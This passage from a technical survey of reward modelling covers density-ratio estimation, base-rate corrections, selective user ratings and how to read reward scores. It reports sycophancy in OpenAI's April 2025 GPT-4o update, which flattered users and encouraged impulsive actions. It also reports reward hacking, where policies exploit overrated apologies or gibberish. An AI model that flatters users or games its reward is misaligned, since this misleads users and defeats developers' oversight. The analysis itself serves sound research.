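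The reference answers account for part of this advantage, since the existing models scored responses in training without them. With another policy, InternLM3 8B, POLAR raised the average from 56.5 to 63.2. Without the first stage, in which POLAR learns to tell models apart, the average was 60.8, and without the reference answers as well, it was 59.7. The first stage therefore added 2.4 points in this experiment, while the references added 1.1. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the references did not improve the average, which was 56.4.

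### Easy and hard negatives

Negatives that differ greatly from the positives are easy to classify but give poor estimates of the ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. A positive with an estimated ratio of $e^{10}$ has a logistic loss of about 0.00005. Raising the estimate to $e^{20}$ reduces the loss by less than that, so both estimates fit the data almost equally well.

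In one example, both distributions are bell curves centred on zero, but one is a million times narrower. The classifier had a single parameter and its model was correct, but with 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was still far from the right value. Over the range tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

Rhodes and colleagues found that the problem appears when the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds about 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). For a 200-token response, that is 0.1 nats per token, which means the positives are on average only about 10% more likely per token under one language model than under the other. A reward model trained on two different sources may therefore estimate the ratio poorly, even if it classifies the sources almost perfectly.

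Easy negatives also stop the scorer from learning subtler differences. In the pairwise loss, each pair affects training in proportion to the probability the scorer gives to the wrong order. Once the scorer can confidently rank a pair by length or topic, it learns almost nothing about correctness from that pair. This helps explain why using captions of other images as negatives transferred so badly.

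Making a negative more obviously wrong does less harm if it still differs from the positive in relevant ways. Li and colleagues compared captions with one word, three words or every eligible word (13.6 on average) changed. As more words were changed, training accuracy rose from 82% to 99.6%, while overall accuracy on the two benchmarks stayed within one percentage point. However, accuracy fell from 63% to 55% on a set of 181 general questions.

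As a remedy, Rhodes and colleagues propose creating intermediate datasets between the two sources, estimating the ratio between each dataset and the next, and multiplying the results. For reward modelling, a developer could place a medium-strength model between a strong one and a weak one and add the two log ratios. The sum would estimate the same quantity as a direct comparison of the strong and weak models, including any reward for the strong model's style, but each classifier would have an easier task.

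Very hard negatives fail instead because they differ little from the positives. If a feature appears in 30% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, about 30 responses from each set are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. But if the feature appears in 27% of the negatives, the developer needs about 1,800 from each.

Pukdee and colleagues varied the negative samples but kept the estimand fixed. They again used 16 artificial items with true scores $r^*$ between −1 and 1, and drew each item as a negative with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r^*}$. An $\alpha$ below zero favours low-scoring items, which make easy negatives, and an $\alpha$ above zero favours high-scoring ones. For each $\alpha$ from −16 to 16, they adjusted the positives so that the log density ratio still equalled the true score up to a constant.

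Accuracy was poor at both extremes of $\alpha$. At $\alpha=16$, an item that scores 0.5 higher than another appears among the negatives about 3,000 times as often. Because the ratio is fixed, the positives concentrate on the same few items, and the scorer learns little about the rest. Connectivity, which measures how well a dataset links responses, was also low at both extremes. Low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

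Pukdee and colleagues then chose the negatives to maximise connectivity and multiplied the true scores by various amounts to vary the gaps between them. The optimised negatives improved accuracy over uniform ones only when the gaps were large, because better connectivity could not make up for the weak signal from small gaps. Their test on four public datasets, described earlier, also suggests that both connectivity and score gaps matter. SHP had higher connectivity than UltraFeedback, but UltraFeedback did better, which they attribute to its larger score gaps.

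*The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) shows that the most efficient negative samples, or noise, are generally not those that most resemble the positives. When the noise is close to the data, or when almost all the samples are noise, the best noise oversamples the outcomes whose probability changes most with the parameter being estimated. Gutmann and Hyvärinen had recommended noise similar to the data for noise-contrastive estimation, and adversarial training also aims for this similarity.

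When data follow a bell curve centred on zero with unknown variance, a small change in the variance leaves the density unchanged at exactly one standard deviation from the centre. Noise samples there carry no information about the variance, so the best noise distribution avoids that point and favours the centre and the tails. If the noise must also follow a bell curve, and there are equal numbers of data and noise samples, the best noise variance is 3.84 times the data variance. A follow-up, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), proves that the best share of noise samples is 50% when the noise and data have the same distribution, though this does not hold in general.

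Chehab and colleagues know the density of their noise and correct for it, so their choice of noise affects only the precision of the estimate. In reward modelling, a different negative source usually changes the quantity being estimated. A developer who can compute a response's probability under both the pool and the negative source could correct for this by subtracting $\log(q/n)$ from the score. In the running example, this would restore equal scores for short and long correct answers. But for a 200-token answer and two different models, the correction could easily be 20 or more, whereas approval rates of 10% and 90% differ by only 2.2 in $\log a$. An error of just over 10% in a correction of 20 would be enough to hide that difference.

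## How mismatched base rates shift or distort the reward

Even when positives and negatives come from the same pool, they can enter the training data at different rates. The base rate (the share of positives) in the training data then differs from the base rate when the model is used. The harm depends on whether this mismatch is constant across all prompts and responses, varies between prompts, or varies between responses.

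Let $a(x,y)$ again be the probability that a user approves of a response. Suppose an approval enters the training data with probability $s_+$ and a disapproval with probability $s_-$. Each time the chatbot shows the response, it adds a positive with probability $a\,s_+$ and a negative with probability $(1-a)\,s_-$. An approval classifier therefore converges to

$$\log\frac{a\,s_+}{(1-a)\,s_-}=\text{logit}\,a+\log\frac{s_+}{s_-}.$$

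If $s_+/s_-$ is the same for every prompt and response, all scores shift by the same constant. If it depends only on the prompt, all responses to a given prompt shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If it depends on the response, the ranking can change.

### The same shift for every response

Suppose users approve of only 5% of responses, but a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of approved and disapproved ones. The classifier gives some response a 0.9 probability of approval, or odds of 9 to 1. In use, disapproved responses outnumber approved ones by 19 to 1, so the correct odds are 9 to 19, a probability of 0.32.

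In general, if positives make up a share $t$ of the training data and $m$ of the responses in use, the correction is

$$\text{logit}\,p_{\text{use}}=\text{logit}\,p_{\text{train}}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}+\log\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

Here it subtracts $\log 19$, or 2.94, from every logit.

The correction comes from case-control studies in medicine. To study a rare disease, researchers recruit people who have it (cases) and people who don't (controls), often in similar numbers, because a random sample would contain hardly any cases. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can fit an ordinary logistic regression to such data as if they had followed a random sample of people over time. The estimated effect of each risk factor on the odds is still right, and only the constant term is wrong. Researchers can correct that term if they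 know how common the disease is.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, brought the method to political science. Their example has 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, and the pair was at war in only 1,042 of them. Keeping every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs would save about 99% of the variable costs of data collection. They say that collecting more than about two to five peaceful pairs for each war is seldom worth the expense.

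Han and colleagues similarly raised the share of messages with a heart from 0.1% to 10%. Applying the correction to their classifier lowers each logit by 4.7, so a score of 50% means a 0.9% chance of a heart. Shifting every logit equally keeps the responses in the same order, but it can change which chatbot has the higher average probability. Suppose every response from one chatbot scores 50%, while half of another's score 90% and half 5%. The first has the higher average, 50% against 47.5%. After correction, the averages are 0.9% and 3.8%, so the second would receive about four times as many hearts. Han and colleagues found that average scores correlated closely with live results, which suggests that this was not a serious problem for the ten versions they compared.

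*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to monitor AI agents as they carry out a task over many steps. It starts with a verifier, a model that scores each step. Classifiers are then trained on a few hundred finished runs, each labelled as a success or a failure, to predict the outcome from the scores so far. Multiplying the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of success gives the density ratio of failing to successful runs. If 80% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run an even chance, the ratio is 4, which means the run's scores so far are four times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

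If the density ratio is correct, a known inequality guarantees that at most 10% of successful runs ever reach a ratio of 10. A variant of the threshold rule based on this inequality failed on two of the three datasets in the main comparison, probably because the ratios were only estimates. Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the threshold from labelled successful runs. The base-rate factor then doesn't affect the decisions, because it multiplies every ratio and the threshold by the same number. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, they allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful runs. Their method caught 78% of the failing runs and stopped 31% of the successful ones. The verifier's raw score caught 84% of the failing runs but stopped 60% of the successful ones.

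### Base rates that differ between prompts

Suppose users approve of 90% of the responses to an easy prompt and 10% of those to a hard one. Typical responses to the two prompts then have logits of 2.2 and −2.2. This gap of 4.4 comes from average difficulty alone, and it is twice the gap between a response with 50% approval and one with 90% on the same prompt.

Balancing the dataset as a whole does not remove this gap, because it shifts every logit by the same amount. Balancing within each prompt does remove it, by subtracting the logit of the prompt's average approval rate, $m(x)$. Pairing each approved response with a disapproved response to the same prompt also removes it.

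Users of a deployed chatbot rarely rate several responses to the same prompt, so a developer usually cannot balance the data this way. Instead, the developer can estimate $m(x)$ from similar prompts, as Jung and colleagues do with a small classifier trained on prompts alone. If the scorer is flexible enough, an error in that estimate changes only the prompt constant. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they sample cases and controls at different rates in different groups. *Efficient estimation in multi-phase case-control studies*, by Lee, Scott and Wild, handles sampling in several stages by adding further constant terms to the regression.

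Whether to remove the gap depends on what the developer wants from the score. The next table gives each prompt two equally common responses.

| Prompt | Response | Approval | Raw logit | Logit after balancing within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Better | 95% | 2.94 | 0.75 |
| Easy | Worse | 85% | 1.73 | −0.46 |
| Hard | Better | 15% | −1.73 | 0.46 |
| Hard | Worse | 5% | −2.94 | −0.75 |

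After balancing, a response that 15% of users approve of scores higher than one that 85% approve of. Training a policy to prefer the better response to each prompt does not require the lost information. But a company needs the raw logit if it wants to pass a question to a person when no available answer is good enough, or to find the topics on which its chatbot does badly.

The raw gap can also mislead. Users may disapprove of coding answers because the code doesn't run, and of answers about politics because they dislike any answer on the subject. Only the first reason shows that the chatbot needs to improve, but both reasons lower the approval rate, and approval labels alone can't distinguish them.

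### Users who choose whether to rate

When users decide for themselves whether to leave a rating, $s_+$ is the chance that a satisfied user leaves one and $s_-$ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. These chances can differ between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose half of users like each of two responses, A and B, and everyone who leaves a rating does so honestly:

| Per 1,000 users | A | B |
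|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 500 | 500 |
| Share of satisfied users who rate | 6% | 2% |
| Share of dissatisfied users who rate | 2% | 6% |
| Thumbs up | 30 | 10 |
| Thumbs down | 10 | 30 |
| Approval among ratings | 75% | 25% |

A might be a warm answer that delights some users and leaves the rest indifferent, and B a blunt answer that satisfied users read without comment. The classifier's logits converge to 1.1 for A and −1.1 for B. If the reference policy writes both equally often and $\beta=1$, training on this reward produces a policy that writes A 90% of the time, even though users like both equally.

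The total number of ratings does not cause this bias. If satisfied and dissatisfied users rate one response at the same 6% rate, and another at the same 1% rate, the term $\log(s_+/s_-)$ is zero for each response.

King and Zeng warn of the same mistake in medicine. A study might compare all the liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. Unlike the sample, the patients were all people who had sought care and found the right specialist, so the regression would partly measure the tendency to do those things. King and Zeng suggest drawing the controls from people who took the same test and turned out to be healthy, or measuring these tendencies and adjusting for them. A chatbot company could likewise ask a random sample of users for a rating, which would help if most of them answered.

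Training on hearts, with silence counted as a negative, biases the reward slightly differently. The positive rate is $a\,s_+$, so when hearts are rare, the logit is close to $\log a+\log s_+$, and doubling a satisfied user's chance of leaving a heart adds about 0.69 to the score. In the data used by Han and colleagues, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The policy trained with the heaviest weight on hearts increased the share of responses containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

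The classifier also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Removing some of these examples with a safety classifier helped only a little. Neither result separates $a$ from $s_+$. Users may like a friendly goodbye more than other messages, or they may be more inclined to react at the end of a conversation.

### Evidence of selective ratings

Ratings are sparse. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat assistant for software developers, reports thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Sparse ratings need not be biased, but several studies suggest that the people who leave them are not typical.

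*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers about 5,000 rated conversations with assistants that guide people through practical tasks. The ratings clustered around 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, which the study attributes to people giving feedback mainly after very good or very bad experiences. But people may also just use the ends of the scale, and the ratings alone can't show what users who left no rating thought.

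*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, likewise warns against comparing rates in conversations that received thumbs ratings to rates in general use, though it still treats trends over time as informative. Those trends are reliable only if the habits of the people who leave ratings stay the same.

More direct evidence comes from *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), which compares users' feedback on a voice assistant with labels from trained annotators. Users answered yes or no to 4,729 of 7,447 requests for feedback, and their answers agreed with the annotators' labels 97.4% of the time. Silence was the most common other outcome, and the annotators judged that most silent users were satisfied. But the assistant could not ask users who interrupted it to end the conversation, and those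 users were often dissatisfied, so the feedback it collected was skewed towards satisfaction.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed chatbot that showed the opposite pattern. Its ratings implied that 34% of interactions were satisfactory, but the corrected figure was 83%. If unequal rating rates explained the whole difference, dissatisfied users would have been about nine times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating. The figures come from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the 83% is an estimate.

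Morandi and Viswanathan also explain why the ratings alone are not enough to correct the distortion. For each topic, a developer observes the rates of thumbs up and thumbs down, but these two numbers depend on three unknowns, the share of users who are satisfied and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings ($s_+$ and $s_-$). In the earlier example, 3% of users gave response A a thumbs up and 1% gave it a thumbs down. Those numbers fit 50% satisfaction with reporting rates of 6% and 2%, 75% satisfaction with reporting rates of 4% for both groups, or 25% satisfaction with reporting rates of 12% and 1.3%. Without further assumptions, the ratings show only that satisfaction is between 3% and 99%.

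To test possible corrections, Morandi and Viswanathan simulated selective ratings of about 10,000 responses from UltraFeedback, counting a GPT-4 score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory. The true share of satisfactory responses was 62%, but the simulated ratings gave 26%. Four statistical models without outside information about reporting rates missed by 22 to 33 percentage points. A fifth model used the rough assumption that about 7% of satisfied users leave ratings and that dissatisfied users are two to three times as likely to do so. It estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. But when the simulated reporting rates did not depend on satisfaction, this model was off by 12.5 points, while the plain average was off by 2.5.

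Testing on held-out ratings would not have revealed the error. One of the biased models predicted new ratings almost as well as the best model, even though its estimate of satisfaction was 26 points too low. A reward model can likewise predict held-out thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings accurately and still rank responses by who chooses to rate them.

These studies show that silent users can differ from those who leave ratings, and that the direction of the bias depends on how a product collects feedback. The effect on rankings follows from the formula, but its typical size is unknown because none of the studies measures $s_+/s_-$ for different responses to the same prompt.

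### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-known case of training on user ratings, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this behaviour to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

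In its longer account, OpenAI says the reward signal it had added from users' ratings is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it also believes user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. Other parts of the update, including memory changes and fresher data, may also have contributed.

Before the release, a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but most of the standard evaluations looked good, and none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because the live tests were favourable.

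Selective rating could explain this episode, but a simpler explanation fits equally well. Most users, including those who left no rating, may have approved of flattery when they read it. The ratings would then have measured immediate approval correctly, and the mistake would have been to treat that approval as quality. OpenAI's emphasis on short-term feedback supports this explanation, as do the live tests, although those relied partly on the same voluntary ratings. OpenAI published no figures on who leaves ratings or how often satisfied and dissatisfied users do so.

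To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have needed ratings from a random sample of users who saw flattering and plainer answers. If the flattering answers had lost their advantage in that sample, selective rating would have been at least partly responsible. If they had kept it, correcting for who leaves ratings would not have solved the problem. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

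### Why the standard correction can fail

The correction for a uniform mismatch is exact only when the network can represent the target and has enough data to learn it. Otherwise, changing the balance of the training data can change the differences between scores as well as their overall level.

Suppose a scorer rates answers only by how many examples they contain and must add the same amount for each example. Among approved answers, 20% contain no examples, 20% contain one and 60% contain two. Among disapproved answers, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The true log density ratio rises by 0.69 with the first example and by 2.20 with the second, so no fixed amount is right for both. Trained on equal numbers of approved and disapproved answers, the scorer adds 1.39 per example. It adds 1.58 if approved answers are very rare and 1.26 if disapproved answers are very rare. Subtracting a constant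 from the scores does not change these amounts. If the scorer also rewarded correctness, the balance of the training data would affect how many examples could offset an error.

Another option is to weight training examples so that positives and negatives count in the proportions found in use. The scorer then learns as much per example as it would from unbalanced data. King and Zeng report that weighting can do better than subtracting a constant when the model is wrong and the sample is large, but is somewhat less precise when the model is right. Neither method recovers the true ratio if the scorer cannot represent it.

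Developers often regularise a model, limiting how far it can move from its starting point, by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, show how this can distort density-ratio estimates when the positive and negative sets differ in size. They study boosting, which builds a classifier by adding small decision trees one at a time, usually starting from a probability of one half for every item. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, the base-rate correction turns that starting value into a density ratio of 9, although a classifier that has learned nothing should give 1. If training stops early, the estimates stay too close to 9.

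This could affect the ranking of responses. A rare response that the classifier has learned little about might keep an estimated ratio near 9 and outrank a common response whose ratio is correctly estimated as 5. Awaya and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the two sets equal total weight, so the starting value represents no difference between them. For a neural reward model, starting the output at the log-odds of the training share would also solve this part of the problem.

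A penalty on large scores can also shrink the gaps between them. In logistic regression, an example with approval probability $p$ adds information in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.0099 when it is 1%. With equal numbers of examples, the same penalty is about 25 times as strong, relative to the data, at 1% approval as at 50%. If base rates differ between prompts, the penalty can shrink the gaps more on some prompts than on others, and subtracting a constant for each prompt does not restore them.

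**Too few positives.** King and Zeng also found that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events in small samples. For a simple model with $n$ examples and an average event rate of $\bar p$, the constant term is off by roughly

$$\frac{\bar p-0.5}{n\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

The error is about −0.05 with ten positives in 1,000 examples and almost the same with ten in 10,000. Allison (2012) likewise stresses in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the problem is a small number of positives rather than a small share. Han and colleagues had 100,000 positives in a million examples, so by this formula the error would be negligible. The error could still matter for a developer who estimates a separate constant for each of many topics, some with only a few approvals.

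The correction also requires the current base rate, which a developer may not know. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a way to estimate it from unlabelled data in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). The method starts with the training rate, corrects every output, takes the average of the corrected outputs as the new rate, and repeats until the rate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained on equal numbers of examples from each class. When the true rate was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, and the network's accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% if the true rate had been known.

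Saerens and colleagues assume that the mix of examples within each of the two classes stays the same and only the classes' proportions change. Improving a chatbot breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, 90% of users approve of response A and 50% approve of response B. If training raises A's share of responses from 50% to 90%, average approval rises from 70% to 86%. The approval rate of each response stays the same, so a classifier trained on the original ratings needs no correction.

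If a developer corrected the outputs for the higher average anyway, A's predicted approval would rise from 90% to 96% and B's from 50% to 72%. The iterative method would be even less accurate. It would treat the large share of A as evidence that approved responses had become more common, and its estimate would rise at every step toward 100% approval. A developer can avoid this mistake by collecting labels for a random sample of the new policy's responses.

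## What can and cannot be read from a reward score

Suppose a reward model gives a response a score of 1.5. The developer may want to know whether the response is good, how much better it is than one that scores 0.5, and whether it is better than a response that scores 1.2 on a different question. The answers depend on how the labels arose and on what the developer does with the score.

### What zero means

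The meaning of a zero score depends on what the model estimates. For an approval classifier trained on labels as they arrive, zero means that half of the people who rate the response approve of it. For the logarithm of a density ratio, zero means that the response is equally common among the positives and the negatives. Neither meaning makes zero the point at which a response becomes good enough to show a user.

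A pairwise model's scores have no natural zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single Bradley–Terry score has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning. For example, in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the answer "I don't know" a score of −7.19. The minus sign means nothing, but it does matter that "Paris is the capital of France." scored higher.

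A developer can create a zero by choosing a reference answer for each prompt and subtracting its score. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a difference of 1.5 means that annotators would prefer the response to the reference 82% of the time. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) did this for two reward models in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt, estimated the 85th percentile of the scores, and subtracted that instead, so a positive result meant that a response scored higher than most of what the language model already wrote.

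### What a gap measures

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a gap of 1 between two reward scores means annotators prefer the higher-scoring response by odds of 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 2 means odds of 7.4 to 1. The second gap is twice the first in log-odds, but it is twice as large in value only if the annotators' errors follow the distribution the model assumes, with the same spread for every pair.

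The gap between two reward scores measures how consistently annotators prefer one response to the other, which can have little to do with how much the difference matters. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer a medical answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and 70% prefer an answer that warns of a dangerous drug interaction to one that omits the warning, while the rest find the warning alarming. The gaps are 4.6 for the spelling mistake and 0.85 for the warning, so the spelling mistake affects the score more than five times as much as the missing warning.

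A network that adds these gaps together would score a well-spelled answer without the warning 3.7 points above a misspelled answer with it, and so predict that annotators choose the well-spelled answer 98% of the time. Annotators who saw the two side by side might well choose the answer with the warning, but the training data may contain no such comparison.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider the extreme case in which everyone prefers one response to another. No finite gap between the two scores is large enough to fit a unanimous preference, even one about a comma, so the fitted scores move apart without limit. The optimal policy then never produces the losing response, however large the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

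### Scores from different prompts and different models

The pairwise loss leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, so comparing scores across prompts requires other data to determine these constants. Comparisons between responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues tried, would do this, as would approval labels if satisfied and dissatisfied users leave them at the same relative rates on every prompt. Logits of 2 and 1 on two prompts would then mean approval rates of 88% and 73%.

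Subtracting a reference answer's score also removes the constant, but the result depends on the reference. A response that beats a weak reference 90% of the time may be worse than one that beats a strong reference half the time.

Two reward models can rank every response identically and still differ in the level and spread of their scores. Multiplying every score by 3, for example, keeps the ranking but multiplies the variance by 9, so researchers often rescale scores before comparing models. After rescaling, a score of 2 might mean two standard deviations above the average on some common set of responses. Rescaling still does not make a model trained on heart emojis comparable with one trained on expert judgments. To be comparable, both models would have to predict the same event, such as approval by a randomly chosen user, and the developer would have to check both sets of predictions against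 the same labels.

### The policy that a reward produces

In reinforcement learning, a score's meaning also depends on the penalty. The introduction gave the optimal policy for a penalty of strength $\beta$, and the derivation is short. For one prompt, write the reward as $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and combine it with the logarithm in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

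Let $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The right side becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

With $\beta=1$ and the response pool as the reference, this gives the difference between DDRO and BCO described earlier. Optimizing the reward $\log a$, where $a$ is the approval probability, reproduces the distribution of approved responses. Optimizing the approval classifier's logit gives responses with high approval rates a larger share than they have in that distribution. If two equally common responses have approval rates of 90% and 99%, $\log a$ gives them shares of 48% and 52%, while the logit gives them 8% and 92%.

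Wang and colleagues also want to reproduce good responses rather than maximise approval. They call a response good if annotators would prefer it to the reference answer, and they want the policy to write what the starting model would write if it wrote only good responses. For a pairwise model this gives the reward

$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference score. It rises almost in a straight line below the reference and flattens above it. Suppose two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the raw scores multiply the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, whereas the transformed scores multiply it by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. When they trained a language model to be both helpful and harmless, the transformed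 rewards did better at every distance from the starting model. With the raw rewards, performance fell as the policy moved far away.

Azar and colleagues use the win rate itself as the reward. Two win rates differ by at most 1, so training can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. The penalty therefore still limits how far training moves the model, even when preferences are unanimous.

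The usual objective generally does not make the policy give each answer as often as people would choose it, as the example from Yun and colleagues' work showed. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that these frequencies match only if $\beta=1$ and the reference policy is uniform.

### Discriminator-guided reinforcement learning

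As an earlier section showed, a policy trained with $\beta=1$ reproduces the positives if its reward is the log density ratio between them and the reference policy. For this reason, *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio as the reward for image generators, with real images as the positives and the original generator as the reference. The paper estimates the ratio without human preferences, using the logit of a discriminator, a classifier trained to separate real images from generated ones.

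Their discriminator was a linear classifier that saw only the features computed by DINOv2, an existing image-recognition network. They trained it for 10,000 steps and then trained the generator against it for 3,000, compared with more than a million steps in the generators' original training. They measured the results with the Fréchet distance, which is lower when the features of generated and real images are more alike. For a generator called SiT, the standard version of this distance fell from 9.38 to 2.62. Across four generators and four ways of computing features, the distance fell in all 16 cases with a tuned penalty and in 15 with $\beta=1$. With guidance, a common technique for improving samples, the starting models' images were already closer to real ones, and training with the tuned penalty lowered the distance in 14 of the 16 cases.

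In theory, $\beta$ should be 1, but the best results came with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.2. With an exact ratio and perfect optimisation, a penalty this light should make the generator overshoot, so training at $\beta=1$ probably stopped short of its target. At $\beta=0.05$ the generator did overshoot and covered less of the variety in real images, and by 0.025 it had collapsed onto a narrow set of high-scoring images.

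The features also changed the target. Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, their method makes the smallest change to the generator needed to match the distribution of the features. A discriminator trained from scratch, without the DINOv2 features, separated the two sources with 95% accuracy but produced the worst generator of those compared. It may have relied on artefacts that have little to do with what makes an image look real.

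The images scored higher on four reward models trained on human preferences, none of which was used in training. Later training on human preferences also worked better when it started from the corrected generator. At the same preference score, the images' brightness and colour stayed closer to those of real photographs. This makes sense if preference training was no longer correcting malformed objects as well as fitting the images to people's tastes.

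### High scores on unusual responses

If a response occurs in neither the positives nor the negatives, its density ratio is zero divided by zero. Other estimands have a similar gap, because people would have opinions of responses outside the pool, but the training data do not contain those opinions. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the pairwise loss recovers Bradley–Terry preferences only for pairs that the comparison distribution can produce.

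A reward model returns a score even for text unlike its training data, and that score depends on the network's architecture, its starting parameters and how it extends patterns from familiar text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points out that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. A high score on an unusual response is therefore trustworthy only if the features that made responses good in the training data also make this one good. The developer can check this by having people label similar responses.

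Optimisation tends to push the policy towards cases where that assumption fails. Suppose the reference policy writes one kind of odd response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points relative to everything else. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy writes it 2% of the time, and with $\beta=0.5$, 99.8% of the time. Underrating it by 10 points instead would have had almost no effect, because the reference policy already almost never writes it. The policy therefore moves towards overrated responses even if the reward model's errors average out to zero.

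In one case reported in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, which earned high scores, until training collapsed.

Xiao and colleagues encountered the problem when they replaced the usual penalty with a bonus for varied output, which in theory makes the policy match people's choices. A model with 1.3 billion parameters stopped producing natural text, and its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. One likely cause is that the reward model did not score gibberish low enough. They then limited the bonus to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference policy and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This restored readable text, and the mismatch with the reward model's preferences was 29% lower than with the standard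 method for one language model and 41% lower for another.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much data trained the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As a policy moves away from its reference, true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and then stalls or falls. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

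$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

They tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator, so the true reward was known. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward reached. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, while a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general pattern of sharply diminishing returns. The experiments used no human annotators, and they selected or reweighted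 sampled responses instead of training a policy.

Developers can collect labels on the new policy's responses and retrain the reward model, so that its training data covers the kinds of responses the policy now produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimisation but that each round brings a smaller gain. An earlier survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), calls generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and policies the central obstacle in reward modelling.

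### Which changes to the score matter

The table shows what happens when a developer changes the scores without changing the ranking of responses to each prompt. Converting log-odds to probabilities is an example of the last kind of change in the table.

| Use | Add a different constant for each prompt | Double every score | Apply the same increasing curve to every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | No effect | No effect | No effect |
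| One threshold for all prompts | Changes which responses pass | No effect if the threshold doubles too | No effect if the threshold changes to match |
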